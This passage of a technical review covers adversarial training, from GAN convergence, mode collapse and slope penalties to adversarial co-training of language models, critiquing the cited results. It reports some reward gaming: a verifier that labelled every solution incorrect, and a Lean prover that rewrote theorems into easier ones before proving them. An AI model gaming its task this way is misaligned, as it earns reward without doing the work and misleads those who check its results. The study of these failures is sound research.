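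Training provably converges from almost any start in which the generator's two centres are distinct, provided the discriminator jumps to the best possible intervals before each generator step. When the discriminator takes gradient steps instead, training often fails, though the evidence for this comes from simulations rather than a proof. In simulations of up to 3,000 steps, some runs oscillated wildly until the generator's two centres merged, and others stopped at the wrong distribution. Letting the generator anticipate five of the discriminator's steps helped, but many runs still failed.

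Li and colleagues trace many failures to what they call discriminator collapse. In their example, the real distribution has centres at −2 and 2, the generated one has centres at −1 and 2.5, and one of the intervals the discriminator labels as real runs from −1 to 0.2. That interval contains about 9% of the real probability and 20% of the generated probability, so it lowers the discriminator's objective. The interval would be best placed to the left of about −1.5, but each small step only shortens it. Once its length reaches zero, it has no effect on the generator and can't grow back. Taking more discriminator steps only makes the collapse happen sooner.

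Arjovsky and Bottou found that a near-perfect discriminator leaves the generator with almost no gradient, but only when real and generated pictures hardly overlap. Bell curves, however, overlap everywhere, so even the best discriminator makes mistakes, and moving a generated centre changes how many it makes.

The overlap can still be too small to help. Suppose the real and generated distributions are each a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Against the kind of optimal discriminator Li and colleagues use, the generator's gradient is about 0.35 when the centres are 1 apart and about 0.0000015 when they are 10 apart. Overlap also doesn't guarantee success when the discriminator is trained by gradient steps, since the distributions overlapped in all of the failed simulations.

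### Slower generators and optimistic steps

Finding the optimal critic at every generator step is impractical for neural networks. Two-time-scale updates approximate this by giving the critic a higher effective learning rate than the generator. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved that this method converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve by making a small change alone. The proof allows for noisy gradients from small batches of data, but it requires learning rates that shrink over time, with the generator's shrinking faster, and a critic whose best reply changes smoothly with the generator.

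That last condition fails in the game $V=xy$, where the critic can keep gaining without limit by raising $y$ when $x$ is positive and lowering it when $x$ is negative. The Dirac-GAN has the same problem, and Mescheder and colleagues found that using two time scales did not help there. A penalty on the critic can fix this. If the critic maximises $xy-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$, its best reply is $y=x/\gamma$. A slow generator then faces an almost ordinary minimisation problem, and with $\gamma=1$ and a step size of 0.1, each step cuts its distance from the equilibrium by 10%.

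Heusel and colleagues' method improved results on several image collections and a text benchmark. They caution that the ratio of the learning rates is only a rough guide, because steps of equal size can disturb the other player by different amounts depending on which player takes them. The generator can sometimes have the higher learning rate.

Another approach changes the direction of the step. In extrapolation, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the new position, and apply those gradients from the old position. Because the trial step has already moved along the circle, the gradients there point slightly inwards. An optimistic step gets a similar effect with one gradient calculation instead of two. If $z$ contains both players' parameters and $F(z)$ the gradients of their losses, it is

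$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

An optimistic step adds the latest change in the gradient to the gradient itself, because the next change is expected to be similar. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that in games such as $V=xy$, optimistic steps make the players' positions converge, not just their average over time. The table compares the methods in that game, with a step size of 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

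| Method | Distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 145 |
| Alternating steps | About 1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.007 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.006 |

The gains on real GANs were much smaller. Gidel and colleagues report that averaging and extrapolation improved two standard measures of image quality by 4% to 6%.

### Adversarial training for process reward models

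Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply optimistic steps to language models. A process reward model is a critic that judges each step of a solution. In their method, APRM, the generator takes a correct step from a maths solution and rewrites it to contain an error that the critic will miss. A program compares the new step with the original, using symbolic, numerical and text-similarity checks, to decide whether it is really wrong. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, and they receive these rewards:

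| Rewritten step | Critic's verdict | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The rewards do not sum to a constant, so the game is not zero-sum, which makes it harder to analyze. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) points out that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a non-zero-sum game of the simple $xy$ type belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

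Juneja and colleagues add a KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs to both players' objectives, each with a coefficient of 0.01. They argue that this makes each objective strongly concave, or curved like a dome, in that player's own output probabilities. They conclude that the game is strongly monotone, meaning that the players' combined update always includes a pull towards the equilibrium that is at least proportional to their distance from it. If $F$ also changes smoothly, optimistic steps with a small enough step size converge at a linear rate, meaning the distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step.

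The last part is standard, but the conclusion about monotonicity does not hold in general. Suppose two players, choosing $x$ and $y$, each maximise $2xy$ minus half the square of their own number. Each objective is strongly concave in that player's own number, and the only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. But at $x=y=1$ both gradients are +1, so the players move away from the equilibrium and keep moving away. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game such as $V=xy$ with the same regularisation, because the interaction terms cancel. In other games, the regularisation has to be strong enough to outweigh those terms, and Juneja and colleagues do not show that theirs is.

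Gidel and colleagues note that ordinary gradient steps also converge at a linear rate when the game is strongly monotone. The guarantee therefore comes from the regularisation more than from the optimistic steps. It also applies to output probabilities, while training changes network weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote, saying that gradient training may not find the equilibrium and that they do not claim to have found it. Their procedure also differs from the theorem's because it uses sampled rewards and clipped updates, and trains each player for five steps while the other stays frozen.

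The results are good, but less so than the headline figure. Juneja and colleagues used the trained critic to guide four larger models through five sets of maths problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest other trained critic, but averaging their published scores gives about 2.3 points. For one model, the printed averages for the two critics differ by 12.6 points, although the gap on any single set of problems is at most 6.4. In a separate test, they used the finished critic as an additional reward when training Gemma-3-12B. The model scored 86.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 83.0% using ReST-MCTS and 80.0% using only the correctness of final answers.

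The most relevant test removes the stabilising parts one at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
| Without the bonus for varied outputs | 80.9% |
| Without optimistic steps | 79.2% |
| Without either | 78.4% |

Optimistic steps add 6.0 points with the bonus but only 2.5 without it. Both parts seem to help, but we can't tell from final accuracy whether the players were circling. One published example does show progress in the generator's errors. On a problem about a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, later misread the rules, and finally averaged two probabilities that needed different weights. Juneja and colleagues call for more work on training dynamics at large scale and on more stable algorithms.

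### What carries over to sampled text

Circling can occur even when the critic's score has no slope for the generator to follow. Suppose people solve a problem by algebra half the time, and a generator does so with probability $p$. If the critic places a penalty $y$ on algebra, the value of the game is $(p-\tfrac12)y$, which is again $V=xy$, with $x=p-\tfrac12$. Near the equilibrium, the generator's average policy-gradient update and the critic's update still give a Jacobian with purely imaginary eigenvalues.

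A KL penalty also damps the cycling in this example. If the reference model uses algebra half the time, the penalty makes the players spiral inwards. With very small steps, each lap ends about 27% closer to the equilibrium when the coefficient is 0.1, and about 3% closer when it is 0.01. If the reference model prefers algebra and the critic is regularised too, the players settle at a point closer to algebra, so the added stability comes with some loss of accuracy.

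The R1 and R2 penalties don't transfer directly to text, because they measure how the critic's score changes when its input changes slightly, and text is discrete, so a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. The closest equivalent is a penalty on the size of the critic's scores, which would have a similar effect in the Dirac-GAN.

The exact guarantees are the least likely to hold in practice. Players that take alternating steps stay on their loop only if the gradients are exact. With sampled gradients, random errors accumulate because nothing pulls the players back to the loop. Two-time-scale theory allows for this noise, but it requires the critic's best reply to change smoothly and guarantees only a local equilibrium. Debate training, in which models argue before a judge, has a similar gap between the theoretical equilibrium and what training reaches.

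Optimistic steps can amplify gradient noise. If the errors in successive gradients are independent and have equal variance, the combination $2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})$ has five times the variance of a single gradient. The correction relies on the small change in the true gradient between two steps, which this noise can easily hide when each estimate comes from a few sampled solutions.

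## What is lost when training collapses?

Researchers use "collapse" for several failures. In mode collapse, the generator's outputs lose their variety. In a late collapse, outputs that have improved for most of a run suddenly become bad. A model can also settle on a strategy that earns reward without doing the task, as the verifier in *RL Tango* did when it called every solution incorrect.

| Failure | What is lost | What can still look normal |
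|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | Variety | The quality of each output |
| Late collapse | Quality | Everything until shortly before the fall |
| Reward without the task | Usefulness | The reward, and even the variety of the outputs |
| Model collapse | Rare kinds of output, over successive models | The common kinds |

Model collapse has a different cause and doesn't involve a critic. It happens when developers train each model in a series on the previous model's outputs. Suppose 1% of human solutions to a problem use an unusual method. A sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of missing that method, and a model trained only on a sample without it can't pass it on to the next. A GAN, by contrast, keeps its real examples throughout training, so its discriminator can still give a high score to a kind of output that the generator has dropped.

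### Eight clusters and one critic

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. At any moment, the generator put almost all of its points in one cluster, and it kept moving from cluster to cluster.

The discriminator scores each point separately, so a thousand copies of one convincing point all score equally well. If the generator puts a share $q_k$ of its points in cluster $k$, which scores $D_k$, its average score is

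$$\sum_{k=1}^{8}q_kD_k.$$

This average is highest when every point is in the best-scoring cluster. Even if that cluster scores 0.51 and the other seven score 0.50, the generator does best against the current discriminator by producing no points in the other seven. Metz and colleagues therefore describe each generator update in an ordinary GAN as a partial collapse towards a single point.

The discriminator then adapts. Each cluster holds one eighth of the real data, so when all the generated points are in one cluster, the optimal score there is 0.125/(0.125 + 1), or about 0.11. The empty clusters score 1. The generator moves to one of them, that cluster's score falls to 0.11, and the score of the cluster it left returns to 1. Training circles as it does in the game $V=xy$, but here the generator's output also lacks variety throughout.

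A generator that allowed for the discriminator's reply would have the opposite incentive. Against a fully adapted discriminator, its loss depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is about 0.50 if it covers one cluster evenly, 0.22 for four, 0.05 for seven and 0 for all eight. Ordinary training misses this because, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, the generator's gradient treats the discriminator as fixed. Metz and colleagues instead simulated $K$ discriminator updates, ending at parameters $\psi_K$, and included their effect in the gradient for the generator's parameters $\theta$:

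$$\frac{dV}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial\psi_K}\,\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}.$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term and omits the second, which measures how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters.

The discriminator's size also affected the variety of images. On a data set with 1,000 kinds of image, each a combination of three handwritten digits, an ordinary GAN produced about 31 kinds when its discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size and 628 when it was half. Ten simulated updates raised these numbers to 327 and 817. A person looking at a few dozen pictures could easily miss that kinds were missing. Metz and colleagues point out that dropping unusual kinds can make the pictures look better, because those that remain are more typical.

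### Late collapse in large image GANs

The best-known reports of sudden collapse come from BigGAN, a family of image generators trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and described in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018). Larger batches and wider networks produced better images sooner, but also made training collapse earlier. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better.

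| Setting | Iterations before collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, batches of 256 | No collapse in 1,000,000 | 18.65 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| Batches of 2,048, networks 50% wider | 295,000 | 9.54 |
| The same, with further changes to the design | 165,000 | 8.51 |

Image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations, so Brock and colleagues reported scores from copies of the model saved just before the collapse. They then resumed training from copies saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations earlier, changing one thing at a time. Doubling both learning rates caused immediate collapse, although the same rates were normally safe at the start of a run. So did lowering only the discriminator's rate. Lowering only the generator's rate could delay collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving.

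When Brock and colleagues froze the generator, the discriminator remained stable. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. The discriminator evidently has to keep up with the generator, but that is not enough, since giving it extra training steps did not reliably prevent collapse. They could prevent collapse completely only by constraining the discriminator so strongly that image quality suffered.

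Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that enlarging their networks without changing other settings often made training diverge. In a wider network, the same learning rate changes the output more at each step, so they halved the rate for each doubling of width. Four sizes of model then trained successfully, and the largest reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at a higher resolution than the runs in the table. That run may have been too short to reach a late collapse, since it processed about 77 million images, counting repeats, while the last BigGAN in the table collapsed after about 340 million.

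Li, You and Huang (2026) describe a slower decline in *ROAD*. They trained text-to-image models that had refined a picture over many steps to produce one in a single step, using only a discriminator's judgement. The discriminator received features from a frozen vision network after a fixed random mixing. FID improved quickly, then oscillated and gradually worsened, while the discriminator's confidence did not change. Drawing a new random mixing every 5,000 training steps prevented the late decline.

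Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the generator and discriminator both adapting to one view of the features. As evidence, they show that the discriminator could no longer separate real from generated pictures when they replaced its usual mixing with a new one. But this was already true after 5,000 steps, and any network trained on one random mixing might fail on another. The improvement from redrawing the mixing is better evidence. In a separate comparison, a discriminator with a plain Transformer on top collapsed outright, while one of the same size trained well when they limited how strongly it could amplify its input. Both decline and outright collapse therefore still occur.

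### Why rewards narrow outputs without an opponent

Language models can lose variety even when the critic never changes. Suppose a generator initially uses eight kinds of solution equally often, and a frozen reward model gives one kind a reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5. The table shows how often the optimal generator uses the favoured kind at different strengths of the KL penalty. It also shows the effective number of kinds, $e^H$, where $H=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$ is the entropy and $q_k$ is the share of solutions of kind $k$. This number is 8 when all kinds are equally common and 1 when only one remains.

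| KL penalty $\lambda$ | Share of the favoured kind | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 7.3 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 5.2 |
| 0.02 | 95% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

Variety can also shrink when the critic makes no mistakes and scores all correct solutions equally. Suppose a generator solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by geometry 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. A verifier gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to the rest, so both methods have an advantage of 0.6. In the simple model that Shang and colleagues analysed, the push on each method is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.18 for algebra and 0.06 for geometry. With very small steps and no KL penalty, by the time 99% of solutions are correct, about 95% use algebra and 4% use geometry.

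A loss of variety alone is not evidence of an adversarial failure. To show that co-training caused the loss, researchers would need to train the same generator against a frozen critic to a similar reward and find that this version kept more variety.

### Games between a proposer and a solver

Some developers train one model to propose problems and another to solve them. The proposer gets more reward when the solver finds its problems difficult, so the problems can get harder as the solver improves. But the solver learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. If the proposer drifts to either extreme, its own reward can vanish too.

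Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, use such a game for theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The proposer combines two existing problems into a harder one, and the solver makes 16 attempts to prove it. If a share $p$ of the attempts succeeds, and the solver alters the statement in a share $m$ of them, the proposer's reward is

$$(1-p)(1-m)\quad\text{if }p>0,\qquad 0\quad\text{if }p=0.$$

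Suppose the solver never alters the statement and each attempt succeeds with probability $s$. The proposer's expected reward is then $1-s-(1-s)^{16}$, where $(1-s)^{16}$ is the chance that all 16 attempts fail. The reward peaks at about 0.78 when $s$ is 17%, and falls to 0.5 when $s$ is 50% and to 0.14 when $s$ is 1%. The rule therefore favours hard problems but gives little reward for nearly impossible ones.

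The problems became harder, but the trained solver could still solve some of them. The original solver's average success rate fell from 29% on the first round's problems to 8% on the fifth's, while the trained solver's rate levelled off at about 20% to 22%. These averages come from 50 problems per round and could hide a mixture of easy and impossible problems. After three rounds of training, the solver proved 80.3% of the 244 theorems in a standard test, up from 77.9%, a gain of six theorems.

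The same experiments show that a solver can avoid its task by changing a theorem into an easier statement and proving that instead. When Wang and colleagues trained the solver without penalties for this, the share of theorems it altered at least once in 16 attempts rose from 43% to 74%. With the penalties, the share stayed below 40%. They penalized changes rather than banning them to preserve the solver's ability to correct itself.

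In *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Allen and Stäblein found both extremes of difficulty in problems from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their results are suggestive at most, because they used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, one run per setting and 50 test problems.

In one run, a high learning rate and a weak KL penalty let the proposer drift towards problems that the solver almost always solved. The proposer earned reward only for problems within a set range of difficulty, so once it left that range, it received no reward to guide it back. The trained solver then failed 19 of the 50 test problems in all 16 attempts and solved another 19 at least 12 times. Allen and Stäblein call this a sign of mode collapse, but in 269 of the 271 failures they checked, the solver reached the length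 limit before giving an answer, so the limit may have caused much of the pattern.

A more cautious proposer wrote problems that were too hard. Its reward was highest when the solver succeeded 40% of the time, but the solver averaged 17% on the steps that produced usable problems. Only 29% of steps produced any, mainly because the program discarded the solvable problems whenever there were fewer than eight. Fixing this brought the difficulty close to the target, but the solver's single-attempt accuracy peaked at 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary training on a fixed set of problems. The solver's reward also collapsed for about 25 steps before recovering, and its test accuracy ended at 36.2%.

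Proposing a solvable problem may be too hard for such a small model. After training on about 400,000 examples, the proposer formatted nearly every problem correctly, but only about 20% had a solution.

### A study that finds no collapse

*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports no obvious mode collapse over three rounds of co-training. Argument mining means finding the claims and premises in a text and how they relate. The generator writes three artificial texts from each real annotated one, and a discriminator tries to pick the real text out of the four. The generator is rewarded more when the discriminator is less sure, and penalized for copying the source.

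Part of the paper's evidence is that the rewards continued to differ, with standard deviations from 0.13 to 0.38. This does not show that the texts were varied, because three texts with the same argument can get different rewards if they overlap with the source by different amounts. In the published formulas, all three texts share the discriminator's part of the reward. GRPO cancels that part by subtracting the group's average, so only the copying penalty can favour one text over another.

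The penalty lies between −0.5 and 0, so the standard deviation of three such rewards cannot exceed 0.29. The reported 0.38 must therefore include something else, such as differences between source texts, unless the program departs from the formulas. A departure is plausible because, under the formulas, a generator trained without the copying penalty would have nothing to learn from, yet its data still trained a better argument-mining model than data from a generator that had learned only from examples.

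Zhang and colleagues also argue that repetitive texts would be easier for the discriminator to recognise, whereas its accuracy dropped after every generator update and usually recovered with retraining. On medical abstracts, for example, it fell from 80% to 63%, then rose to 86%. But a generator that moves between the eight clusters would cause the same drops, because each new cluster would fool the discriminator until it was retrained.

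The generated data are better evidence. When plotted, their argument structures were more spread out than those of the original texts, and adding them to the training data improved three argument-mining models. Severe collapse therefore seems unlikely in these runs, though three rounds may be too few to reveal a slow loss of variety.

### Variety in automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one model, the adversary, writes prompts that expose another model's faults. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the second model also trains on those prompts, and a reward model judges its answers. Zheng and colleagues prove that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium under certain assumptions, and report that the resulting models generalise better. Such training depends on varied prompts, because a model that sees only one kind may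 learn to handle only that kind.

If the adversary's reward depends only on whether each prompt exposes a fault, it has an incentive to repeat whatever works most often and to switch once the tested model adapts, like the generator in the eight-cluster example. A falling success rate can mean either that the tested model has improved or that the adversary has stopped exploring.

Researchers can measure the variety of prompts by comparing the wording of every pair, comparing their meanings using another model's numerical representations, or sorting the faults they expose into categories and calculating the effective number of categories. These measures can give different results, because a thousand rewordings of one prompt may share few phrases while testing only one fault.

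An objective can restore variety by giving less reward for kinds of prompt that are already common. Suppose there are eight categories of fault, and the adversary's prompts succeed 60% of the time in one and 50% in the others. Let the reward for category $k$ be $r_k-\beta q_k$, where $r_k$ is the success rate, $q_k$ is the category's share of recent prompts and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The adversary's mix of prompts stops changing when every category it uses gives the same reward. With $\beta=0.5$, it uses the easiest category for 30% of its prompts and each of the others for 10%, so the effective number of categories is 7.2. With $\beta=0.2$, the easiest category's share rises to 56% and the effective number falls to 4.6. At $\beta=0.1$ or below, the adversary uses only the easiest category.

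An entropy bonus or a stronger KL penalty keeps the adversary's prompts more varied, but if it acts on the wording, the adversary can satisfy it by rewording the same prompts. A novelty bonus can also reward new prompts that expose no fault. Giving the bonus only when a prompt exposes a fault removes the incentive to write such prompts.

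## Which methods keep training stable?

A method that prevents one failure can make another more likely. Restraining a critic keeps its scores informative but can make it easier to exploit. Training it harder can lead it to reject everything the generator writes. Methods for image GANs mostly limit the critic's slope, which is how fast its score changes as the image changes. Recent methods for language models instead control the critic's training data, when it is updated and the size of its rewards.

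### A critic whose score doesn't flatten out

Suppose the real data consist of the single number 0, and the generator always outputs the number $t$. The two distributions don't overlap unless $t=0$, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of $\ln 2$ whether $t$ is 100 or 0.001. Minimising this divergence therefore gives the generator no gradient to move $t$ closer to 0.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Here it is exactly $t$, so its slope is 1 no matter how far away the generator is. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) give the same argument for two parallel lines. They also prove that, when the generator is an ordinary neural network, the distance changes continuously with the generator's parameters and has a derivative almost everywhere.

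Finding the cheapest way to move probability between two sets of pictures is impractical, so they use an equivalent formula:

$$W=\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)],$$

where $f$ can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. A neural network, the critic, plays the part of $f$. In the example, the best critic gives the real point a score of 0 and the generated point a score of $-t$, and its score rises steadily all the way from the second to the first. A perfect discriminator would score them 1 and 0 and be flat around both.

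A stronger Wasserstein critic gives the generator a better signal, so Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training it to its optimum. In practice, they take five critic steps for each generator step. They also trained a standard GAN discriminator and a Wasserstein critic to the optimum at telling two bell curves apart. The discriminator's score flattened out, while the Wasserstein critic's became an almost straight, sloping line.

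They also argue that an optimal critic makes mode collapse impossible, but real training only approximates such a critic. Mescheder and colleagues showed that with a fixed number of critic steps per generator step, the generator and critic can still circle without converging. The critic's constant slope helps when the generator is far from the target, but it pushes the generator just as hard when it is almost there.

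### Three ways to limit the slope

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by weight clipping. After each update, they moved any weight outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of that range. The maximum slope depends heavily on the network's shape. If each unit in a layer has 50 inputs, the layer can pass on at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 of the largest change in its inputs, and ten such layers can pass on at most a thousandth. With 200 inputs per unit, each layer can double a change, and ten layers can multiply it by about 1,000.

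Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. A narrow clipping range can make gradients vanish in deep networks. With a wide range, the weights take a long time to reach their limits, so the critic takes longer to reach its optimum. *Recognition and Synthesis of Object Transport Motion* (2020), a study of human movement, notes that clipping also limits the critic's strength.

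*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) introduced a replacement, which adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x}f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real example and a generated one. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) explains that the penalty avoids the computational problems of clipping. The penalty acts on the slope directly, so the network's shape matters less. But it controls the slope only near the sampled points, and each update takes extra computation because it differentiates a derivative. It also pulls the slope towards 1 even when the generator is already perfect, so it lacks the convergence guarantee of the zero-centred penalties.

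Spectral normalisation, introduced in 2018, divides each layer's weights by the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch an input. If a layer can stretch an input to at most four times its length, dividing its weights by 4 reduces that limit to 1. When no layer or activation function can stretch its input, the whole network's slope is at most 1. The method adds little computation because the estimate of the maximum stretch needs only a small update at each step. However, the limit applies everywhere, including regions with no data, so it can restrict the critic more than training requires.

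### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combine slope penalties with a loss designed to prevent mode collapse. In their model, R3GAN, the discriminator compares each generated picture with a real one. With a higher score $D$ meaning "more likely generated", the value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big],\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}),$$

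where $G(z)$ is a generated picture and $x$ a real one. In an ordinary GAN, a single boundary may separate all the real pictures from all the generated ones. The generator can then do well by moving its pictures just across that boundary, even if they are all alike. The paired loss in effect sets a boundary near each real picture. Earlier work had proved that it has no local minima in which the generator leaves out part of the data.

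Gradient descent can still fail to reach the right solution. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the paired loss alone does not always converge, and that adding either R1, the slope penalty at real examples, or R2, the penalty at generated ones, makes it converge from a start close enough to the equilibrium. They then tested the combinations on 1,000 kinds of image made from three handwritten digits:

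| Loss | Slope penalties | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | R1 | Training diverged |
| Paired | R1 | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

Using both penalties made training stable, and the paired loss restored the missing variety. R1 alone can fail despite the proof because the proof applies near equilibrium, and a new generator is far from it. The generator's pictures look nothing like the real ones, so R1, which flattens the discriminator around real pictures, has little effect on the discriminator's slope around generated ones. That slope exploded in the failed runs, and changing the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 did not help with the paired loss.

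On 256-by-256 photographs of faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading older design of similar size. Most of the improvement probably came from better networks. In shorter runs, removing StyleGAN2's special features raised its FID from 7.5 to 12.5. Adding the new loss lowered it to 11.7, and switching to modern network designs then lowered it to 7.0. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss's stability made it possible to replace the old networks, but none of these runs combined the modern networks with the old loss.

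*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos, citing its stability.

### Four recipes for language models

Slope penalties don't apply directly to text, so language model developers use other safeguards. Four recent training methods combine these safeguards in different ways.

Damani and colleagues trained their bug-fixing model with VARL (July 2026), which multiplies a verifier's verdict, 0 or 1, by a discriminator's score. R-AIRL, the inverse-reinforcement-learning method of Fanconi and colleagues, trains a critic on expert solutions and uses no separate verifier. Wang's TraceForge (October 2026) is a method for writing the reasoning behind a given answer.

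*Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth recipe, DiDi-Instruct. It works with diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in many words at each step. A student model learns to generate text like a teacher's in far fewer steps, and a discriminator estimates how much more likely a text is to come from one model than the other.

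| Recipe | What strengthens the critic | What restrains the critic or its rewards |
|---|---|---|
| VARL | 20 warm-up steps; old samples in its training data | No updates unless accuracy is below 80%; rewards between 0 and 1 |
| R-AIRL | 250 warm-up steps; three updates per generator update; old samples | Clipped rewards |
| TraceForge | At least as large as the generator; five rounds of co-training | Initial training stops at a probability margin of 0.2 |
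| DiDi-Instruct | Starts as a copy of the teacher's network; warm-up | Clipped rewards; spectral normalisation in its last layers |

A warm-up trains the critic while the generator stays frozen. The critic usually starts as a language model with a new output layer, so its first scores are arbitrary, and a generator trained on them would learn from noise. In Ye and colleagues' distillation experiment, the student did worse when its discriminator had no warm-up. The experiment doesn't show how long the warm-up should last. Recipes use very different lengths, which reflect their designers' choices more than any published comparison.

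### Holding back a critic that is too strong

VARL's discriminator starts from the same model as the generator and could soon learn to recognise almost everything the generator writes. This would also weaken the verifier's signal. Suppose four of eight bug fixes pass the tests, and the discriminator scores each of those four at 0.5. Their reward is 0.5 and the average across all eight is 0.25, so their advantage is +0.25. If the discriminator scores them at 0.001 instead, their advantage falls to +0.0005, although they are just as correct. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the difference, but VARL omits this step. An optimiser that rescales small gradients could partly compensate.

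Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%. On equal numbers of human and generated answers, the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.6. While the generator is further than that from human writing, the rule keeps the discriminator less accurate than it could be.

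TraceForge's critic first trains on 10,000 pairs of real and generated reasoning. Wang stops this stage once the critic gives the real text a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated text, such as 0.6 against 0.4. In each of the five co-training rounds, the generator then writes 5,000 pieces of reasoning. Those the critic mistakes for real become its training data, and the rest become preference pairs for the generator. If the critic were perfect, it would get no new training data, and if it were very weak, the generator would get almost none.

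An outside model rated how likely the reasoning was to be real. Its average rating for generated reasoning rose from 0.54 before co-training to 0.68 after, compared with 0.66 for real reasoning. When the critic chose the best of four attempts, the average was 0.82. A rating so far above that of real reasoning suggests that the critic and the outside model both score reasoning higher when it exaggerates typical features.

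Wang also trained student models on the results, using the same answers from a stronger model but different reasoning. Students given TraceForge's reasoning scored 68.3% on a coding test, while those given the stronger model's own reasoning scored 64.6%. On a second coding test, the scores were 59.5% and 52.4%. Wang trained each student only once, and the 3.7-point lead on the first test is small compared with the swings within the comparison student's run, where the score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and recovered to 64.6%. Every comparison also involves the whole pipeline, so none isolates the effect of the margin, the critic's size or the co-training.

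### Removing shortcuts from the comparison

A critic cannot use a feature to separate two groups if the feature is equally common in both. VARL and R-AIRL rely on this for opposite purposes.

In VARL, the verifier checks correctness and the discriminator scores style. The discriminator's generated examples include only answers that passed the verifier. The human answers are also correct, so the discriminator can't use correctness to tell the two groups apart. Excluding failed answers does little harm, because they earn 0 regardless of the discriminator's score.

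In R-AIRL, the critic has to learn to reward correct solutions, but it can learn to reward style instead. Fanconi and colleagues tested their answer agreement rule, which counts a generated solution as a good example if its answer matches the expert's. A 3-billion-parameter generator solved 31% of GSM8K problems without this rule and 56% with it. The correlation between the critic's rewards and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

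Adding expert solutions with deliberate errors hardly changed the generator's accuracy, which stayed between 56% and 58%, but it improved the critic. Using the critic to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy by 8 percentage points before the addition and by 18 with the most helpful kind of error.

Answer agreement depends on comparable final answers, and it counts a solution as good even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. For stories, which have no final answer, Damani and colleagues removed shortcuts by changing what the discriminator reads. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training was more stable and the verifier's reward was higher when the discriminator read only another model's description of each story's plot, style and tone. However, it will then miss any fault the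 description leaves out, such as a clumsy sentence.

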